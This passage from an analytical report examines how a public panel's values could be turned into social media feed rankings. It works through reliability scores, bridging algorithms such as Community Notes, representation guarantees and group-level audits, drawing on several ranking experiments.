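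### From stored opinions to a live panel

These tests mostly used strangers with little reason to care how the text turned out. The Habermas Machine's designers also ran an online assembly of 200 people who matched the British population on several traits, but it met for three one-hour sessions, heard no experts and had no decision to make. The researchers had also screened out questions likely to provoke offensive comments, and a panel on hostile posts could hardly avoid such questions. Hafid and colleagues worked from stored votes, so no participant saw the selected opinions or changed their mind because of them.

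None of these studies tested the software against people who were trying to influence it. On a live panel, people would learn how the software worked and adapt to it. Thirty members who wanted a stronger penalty could submit nearly identical paragraphs to make their argument look more common, or a campaign group could circulate a critique for sympathetic members to paste in.

The tests also ended before anyone acted on a summary. An engineer may read one smooth paragraph more carefully than a list of 13 comments, or may take its smoothness as a sign that the panel had no serious objections.

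## Tests of turning a panel's decision into a ranking

Suppose the panel's report reaches the engineers intact, and its main recommendation on news is "give reliable sources more weight, without silencing small communities". A ranking system can't apply that recommendation directly. Somebody has to choose a measure of reliability, a way to score posts on it, a weight, a definition of silencing and a test for the new feed. If the operator's staff make those choices alone, they may decide much of what the panel thought it had settled.

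Researchers have tested most of these steps separately, some of them on people's real feeds. Researchers or individual users, rather than a mini-public, chose the values for every ranking tested. The tests therefore show whether engineers can build a value into a feed and what happens when they do, but not whether an operator would build in a panel's values faithfully.

### Measuring reliability

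One simple measure of reliability is a published rating of each outlet. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) used scores out of 100 from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. It counted outlets scoring 60 or more, such as CNN and Fox News, as trustworthy, and the rest, such as Breitbart and Daily Kos, as untrustworthy. Engineers can look up these ratings instantly, but this method gives an outlet's careful and careless articles the same score, and it doesn't work for outlets that nobody has rated.

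Outlets that serve small communities may well have no reliability rating. We can add a fourth post, D, to the three about the hospital. It comes from the newsletter of a small language community and has a predicted engagement of 0.4. With the panel's weights of 0.4 for engagement and 0.6 for reliability, post B scores 0.68, C scores 0.54 and A, the rumour, scores 0.48.

| What the engineers do about D's missing rating | D's reliability | D's score | Order of posts |
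|---|---|---|---|
| Treat it as unreliable | 0 | 0.16 | B, C, A, D |
| Give it a middling score | 0.5 | 0.46 | B, C, A, D |
| Ask the newsletter's readers | 0.8 | 0.64 | B, D, C, A |

Two of the three methods ranked the community's newsletter below an angry rumour, and the panel had not voted on any of the three. Asking readers for ratings isn't clearly right either, because fans of a conspiracy site would also rate that site highly.

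### How a weight can lose its force

Even a weight that the panel fixes in writing can lose its intended effect. Suppose the people who rate reliability become more cautious and avoid both ends of the scale. Their scores for A, B and C change from 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5 to 0.44, 0.56 and 0.50. They still consider B the most reliable and A the least, and the weights are still 0.4 and 0.6. But A now scores 0.624, C 0.540 and B 0.536, so A, the rumour, ranks first again.

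An operator could cause this by accident or on purpose. It could also add a viewing-time signal with a weight of 1, which would cut reliability's share of the total weight from 60% to 30% without changing the panel's number.

Members could protect their decision better by approving examples as well as weights. They might record which post should rank higher in each of 50 pairs. The engineers could then use any formula that agreed with the panel on at least 45 pairs. Members and outside groups would need to supply some of the pairs, because otherwise the operator could choose easy ones. The dialect speakers, for instance, would want several pairs that included their ordinary teasing.

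### Whether people can recognise their values in a feed

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* is the most complete test of turning values into a ranking. The researchers took 19 values, such as caring, tradition and achievement, from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. GPT-4o, a language model, scored each post from 0 to 6 on how strongly it supported each value. Each value had a weight between −1 and 1, and the software ranked posts by the weighted sum of their scores.

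The researchers found that the model's scores were on average 0.95 points away from the human raters' consensus, while an individual rater's were 1.07 points away from the consensus of the others. The model performed well by this measure, but the consensus can itself be wrong about a minority. If most raters misread a joke in a minority dialect as hostile, a model that agrees with them will repeat their mistake.

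In the first experiment, 141 American X users completed a questionnaire about their values. The software then re-ranked up to about 270 posts from each person's feed by one of the values that mattered most to them. Participants saw the top 20 posts from this ranking and the top 20 from X's ranking side by side, without labels, and said which feed contained more of that value. They were right in 76.1% of trials. They recognised caring about 90% of the time, but did no better than chance on "interpersonal conformity" (avoiding upsetting other people).

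In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Those who changed one value later recognised their feed in 72.6% of trials, and those who changed more than one did so in 61.5%. Guessing would give 50%, so these figures overstate how often people saw the difference. If people either see the difference or guess, a success rate of *p* means they see it in 2*p* − 1 of trials, which is about 45% with one value and 23% with several.

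The evidence that recognition declines is fairly weak. Recognition did not decline significantly with each additional slider. The difference between one value and several was statistically significant, but the researchers found it in an exploratory analysis they ran after noticing the drop.

A panel that combined reliability with several other values might be unable to tell the new feed from the old one, even if the operator had followed the panel's instructions exactly. The re-ranked feeds did differ from X's, with an average rank correlation of only 0.06 between their orders. Members could check one value at a time by eye and use measurements to check the combination.

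The researchers also had to work with posts that X had already selected for each user. If someone wanted more posts about achievement and X had supplied none, the sliders couldn't add any. Likewise, if an earlier filter had removed the community's newsletter, the panel's weights couldn't restore it, even if the operator applied them faithfully in the final ranking.

### Judging the new feed by clicks

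Once a new ranking works, companies usually judge whether it is an improvement by how people respond to it, but Kim and colleagues found that these responses can be a poor guide to what people want.

In one study, young Americans had one minute to scroll through eight Facebook posts and react naturally. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same kinds, according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality posts, but had not engaged with such posts any more than with low-quality ones.

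In interviews, the participants then arranged posts from a set of 15 into a feed for an imaginary user. Their feeds were less similar to an engagement-based ranking than random feeds were, and had more trustworthy sources near the top. The feeds were about as politically mixed as the engagement-based one, so choosing deliberately did not lead people to shut out opposing views.

The study cannot show how common this gap is, because it covers only 20 people aged 18 to 24 and the researchers had excluded anyone who showed no gap. The definition was also easy to meet. Someone counted as having a gap if they engaged with a kind of low-quality post to which they gave one coin or none. A person who spread ten coins as evenly as possible over eight posts would give most of them just one.

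Even so, the study describes a risk that any panel would face. A panel's verdict is a stated preference reached after days of thought. If the operator keeps the new feed only if clicks don't fall, it is judging the panel's decision by a measure the panel wanted to give less weight.

### Moving hostile posts down real feeds

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in November 2025) tested a ranking change without X's cooperation. During the 2024 presidential campaign, 1,256 Americans used a browser extension that could rearrange their X feeds as they loaded.

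The team's earlier draft, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes how a language model checked political posts for eight features, including hostility towards the other party and support for undemocratic practices. The researchers classified a post as polarising if it had at least four of them. About a tenth of the content in participants' feeds met this threshold. For a week, the extension moved these posts far down some participants' feeds and added more of them to other participants' feeds, while control groups' feeds kept their usual order.

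People who saw fewer such posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers compare each shift to about three years of change in American attitudes. The 95% confidence interval for seeing fewer posts runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be much smaller. People who saw fewer posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but this did not last until the survey after the experiment.

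About 74% of participants did not notice the extension affecting their experience. A ranking can therefore change how people feel without their noticing, which is another reason for a panel not to rely on what its members notice.

The draft reports no statistically significant change in how often people visited X or how often they liked or shared posts. But people shown fewer polarising posts liked 4.15% of what they saw, about a sixth less than the 4.96% in the control group. The experiment may have been too small to tell whether this difference was real. The researchers expect any effect to be small. An operator could cite the lack of a significant effect to justify launching the change, or the lower like rate to justify not launching it.

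Other trials suggest that feeds can be changed without reducing enjoyment or engagement. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that ‘diversifying’ social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes a redesign that reduced toxic political content without making the platform less enjoyable. Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* announces a similar result from a project that collected six months of feed data, although its organisers still had much analysis to do.

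None of this shows that the public wants an operator to move hostile posts down. The eight features came from earlier research, and members of Meta's climate forum generally opposed downranking misleading posts. A panel might support the idea but require a post to have six of the features instead of four, so many fewer posts would be moved down.

### Bridging against other rankings

An engineer might try to satisfy "without silencing small communities" by promoting posts that opposing groups both approve of. Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen (2024), in *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*, tested this kind of bridging in an experiment with about 1,500 Americans. About 500 of them voted on 72 short posts covering six topics. The other 1,000 or so gave their opinion on each topic, saw three of the posts, and then gave their opinion again. The researchers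 randomly assigned each person one of five ways to choose the posts:

- Random choice.
- Plain engagement, meaning the posts with the most votes, up or down.
- Personalised engagement, meaning the posts that the person's own political side upvoted most.
- Bridging, meaning the posts whose upvotes came most evenly from liberals and conservatives.
- "Intelligence", meaning the posts that the other side upvoted and the person's own side tended to pass over. These might contain facts that the person's allies neglect.

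Three topics were matters of opinion, such as whether religion has been good for humanity, and the others were predictions, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record. The researchers repeatedly drew groups of 100 people from each condition and compared them. In this table, 50% means no difference between the conditions.

| Compared with | Chance that bridging did more for consensus | Chance that "intelligence" did more for the group's accuracy |
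|---|---|---|
| Personalised engagement | 65% | 60% |
| Plain engagement | 38% | 17% |
| Random choice | 35% | 67% |
| Bridging | – | 57% |
| "Intelligence" | 33% | – |

Bridging produced more consensus than personalised engagement but less than the other three methods, including choosing posts at random. "Intelligence" ranking produced more consensus than bridging, but did much worse than plain engagement on accuracy. The clearest result was that personalised engagement, the closest of the five to an ordinary feed, led to the least consensus and the least accurate beliefs, although participants rated its posts the most insightful.

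The peer-reviewed conference paper, *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (2026), likewise reports only "partial support" for the two alternatives. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* goes further, stating that the "intelligence" algorithm improved accuracy compared with engagement-based ranking. The 2024 figures support this only for the comparison with personalised engagement-based ranking. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* adds that the effects varied greatly by topic. With only three predictions, a few unusually persuasive posts could have determined the accuracy results.

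The poor result for bridging may also reflect how Burton and colleagues defined it. Suppose 250 liberals and 250 conservatives vote. Under their definition, a post with 20 upvotes from each side ranks above one with 150 liberal and 100 conservative upvotes, because its support is perfectly balanced. The maximin rule, which ranks posts by their lowest share of support in any group, puts the second post first, because its lowest share is 40% and the first post's is 8%. Both rules are forms of bridging, so a panel that asked only for "bridging" would leave the operator to choose between them.

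### How Community Notes finds agreement

X's Community Notes uses another form of bridging to decide which volunteers' notes to show beneath posts. Its software predicts the rating that user *u* will give note *n*, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful:

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here μ is a baseline for all ratings, and $i_u$ is how generous the user tends to be. The software places each user at a point $f_u$, and each note at a point $f_n$, on a scale of viewpoints that it works out from the pattern of ratings. The term $i_n$ is the note's helpfulness after allowing for viewpoint. The software looks for the values that best fit all the ratings, with a penalty that stops a handful of ratings from having too much effect. In the version that X first published, a note appeared if its $i_n$ reached 0.40.

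Suppose 80 raters are at 1 on the scale and 20 are at −1, the baseline is 0.2, and everyone is equally generous. Leaving out the penalty, the model treats two notes like this:

| Note | Rating from the 80 | Rating from the 20 | Plain average | $f_n$ | $i_n$ | Appears? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.4 | 0.3 | No |
| Q | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.5 | Yes |

P has the higher simple average rating, but its support depends on raters' viewpoints. The larger camp cannot get P published by recruiting another thousand like-minded raters, which protects the smaller camp.

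If every note on a topic divides the camps as P does, no note will appear, however accurate. This may be one reason Meta's version covered so few of the false posts in the Instagram comparison described earlier, though a shortage of volunteers could produce the same result.

### Minorities the scale does not measure

A single scale of viewpoints can also miss a minority altogether. Suppose dialect speakers make up 8% of each camp, and someone writes a note explaining that a phrase in a post is a greeting, not a threat. The dialect speakers rate the note 1, and everyone else, never having heard the phrase, rates it 0.3. Each camp's average is then about 0.36, so $i_n$ is about 0.16 and the note does not appear.

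Someone else writes a note wrongly describing the phrase as a threat. The dialect speakers rate it 0 and everyone else rates it 0.7. Each camp's average rating is about 0.64, so $i_n$ is about 0.44 and the false note appears. The software measures only the divide between the two camps, so it counts this as agreement across the divide when most people in both camps make the same mistake.

Bridging therefore protects groups that the software treats as sides, but it can bury what other groups know. Burying an unpopular view is sometimes right, as when the view calls for harassment. Requiring broad agreement is reasonable before attaching a correction to a stranger's post, but a feed that required it for everything it showed would have little room for a small community's news.

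### What a guarantee of representation costs

Justified representation is a closer translation of "without silencing". It requires that every large enough group with a shared preference gets something. Revel and colleagues, who worked at Meta, measured what would be lost by requiring it. They used comments on campus protests from two sessions of about 300 Americans each. For each of ten questions, they chose the eight best comments under three scoring methods, then chose again with justified representation required.

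| What the score measured | People with no comment they approved of, before | The same, with the guarantee | Score given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total approvals, standing in for engagement | 18% | 5% | About 5% |
| Lowest approval among left, centre and right (bridging) | 15% | 4% | About 6% |
| Software's rating of the text for qualities such as respect and reasoning | 4% | 2% | About 15% |

The guarantee lowered scores only slightly because one or two comments were always enough to satisfy it, and the remaining places could go to the highest-scoring comments. This is likely when opinions fall into a few large clusters. In the worst case the researchers could construct for bridging, the guarantee would reduce the score of a list of eight comments by seven-eighths. Bridging alone is not a substitute for the guarantee, since it satisfied the guarantee on only half of the ten questions.

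The 5% figure does not mean that people would use a service only 5% less, because nobody saw the re-ranked comments and many of the approvals were the data platform's predictions. Revel and colleagues want live tests before anyone relies on the result. On a real platform, software would also have to infer approval from likes, and people may like posts they don't want more of.

The guarantee also leaves out small groups. With eight places, a group needed about 38 of the 300 participants to qualify. For a feed's top 20 posts, a group would need 5% of users, so the religious minority, at 4%, would miss out. A panel could ask for the guarantee to cover the top 25 posts instead, which would lower the threshold to 4%, but users may never scroll that far.

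### Auditing the feed group by group

Auditing a classifier is much easier than auditing its effects on people. Revel and colleagues cite research showing that software for judging civility disproportionately flags comments in African-American English and comments about encounters with racism. An auditor could look for the same problem by testing the classifier on 200 harmless posts in the minority dialect and 200 in the standard language. If the true error rates are 20% for the dialect posts and 5% for the others, the audit should find a gap of about 15 percentage points, with a standard error of about 3. Dialect speakers should help decide which posts are harmless, or the audit could repeat the classifier's mistakes.

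Detecting effects on people requires far larger samples. The field experiment on X found no detectable difference between supporters of the two parties. But the part of the experiment that reduced polarising posts had 727 people, so a minority of 4% would have had only about 29 members. The margin of error was about 2 degrees for the whole sample and would have been about 10 degrees for that minority. So the change could have harmed them considerably without the experiment detecting it.

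An audit of silencing also needs a starting date. Suppose the panel rules that no small community may lose more than a tenth of its views. If an update last year cut the newsletter's share of views from 4% to 2%, an audit that measures losses from today would still allow a fall to 1.8%. An operator that chose the starting date could therefore comply with the rule without reversing most of the earlier loss.

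The operator then decides whether to launch. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* acknowledges that platforms often base this decision mainly on engagement. A panel could vote in advance on the largest loss it would accept, such as 3% fewer visits over three months, and the operator could promise to keep the new ranking unless the loss was greater. Without such a limit, the operator could treat almost any fall in use as a reason to abandon the panel's decision.

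On an open network, a panel might not need the operator's permission. Members of the Ranking Challenge team are building GreenEarth, open-source software that would let people create their own feeds for Bluesky and related apps. A panel could commission a feed there, publish its formula and let anyone audit it. But the feed would reach only the people who chose it, and the readers who most enjoyed the hospital rumour would probably keep their current feeds.
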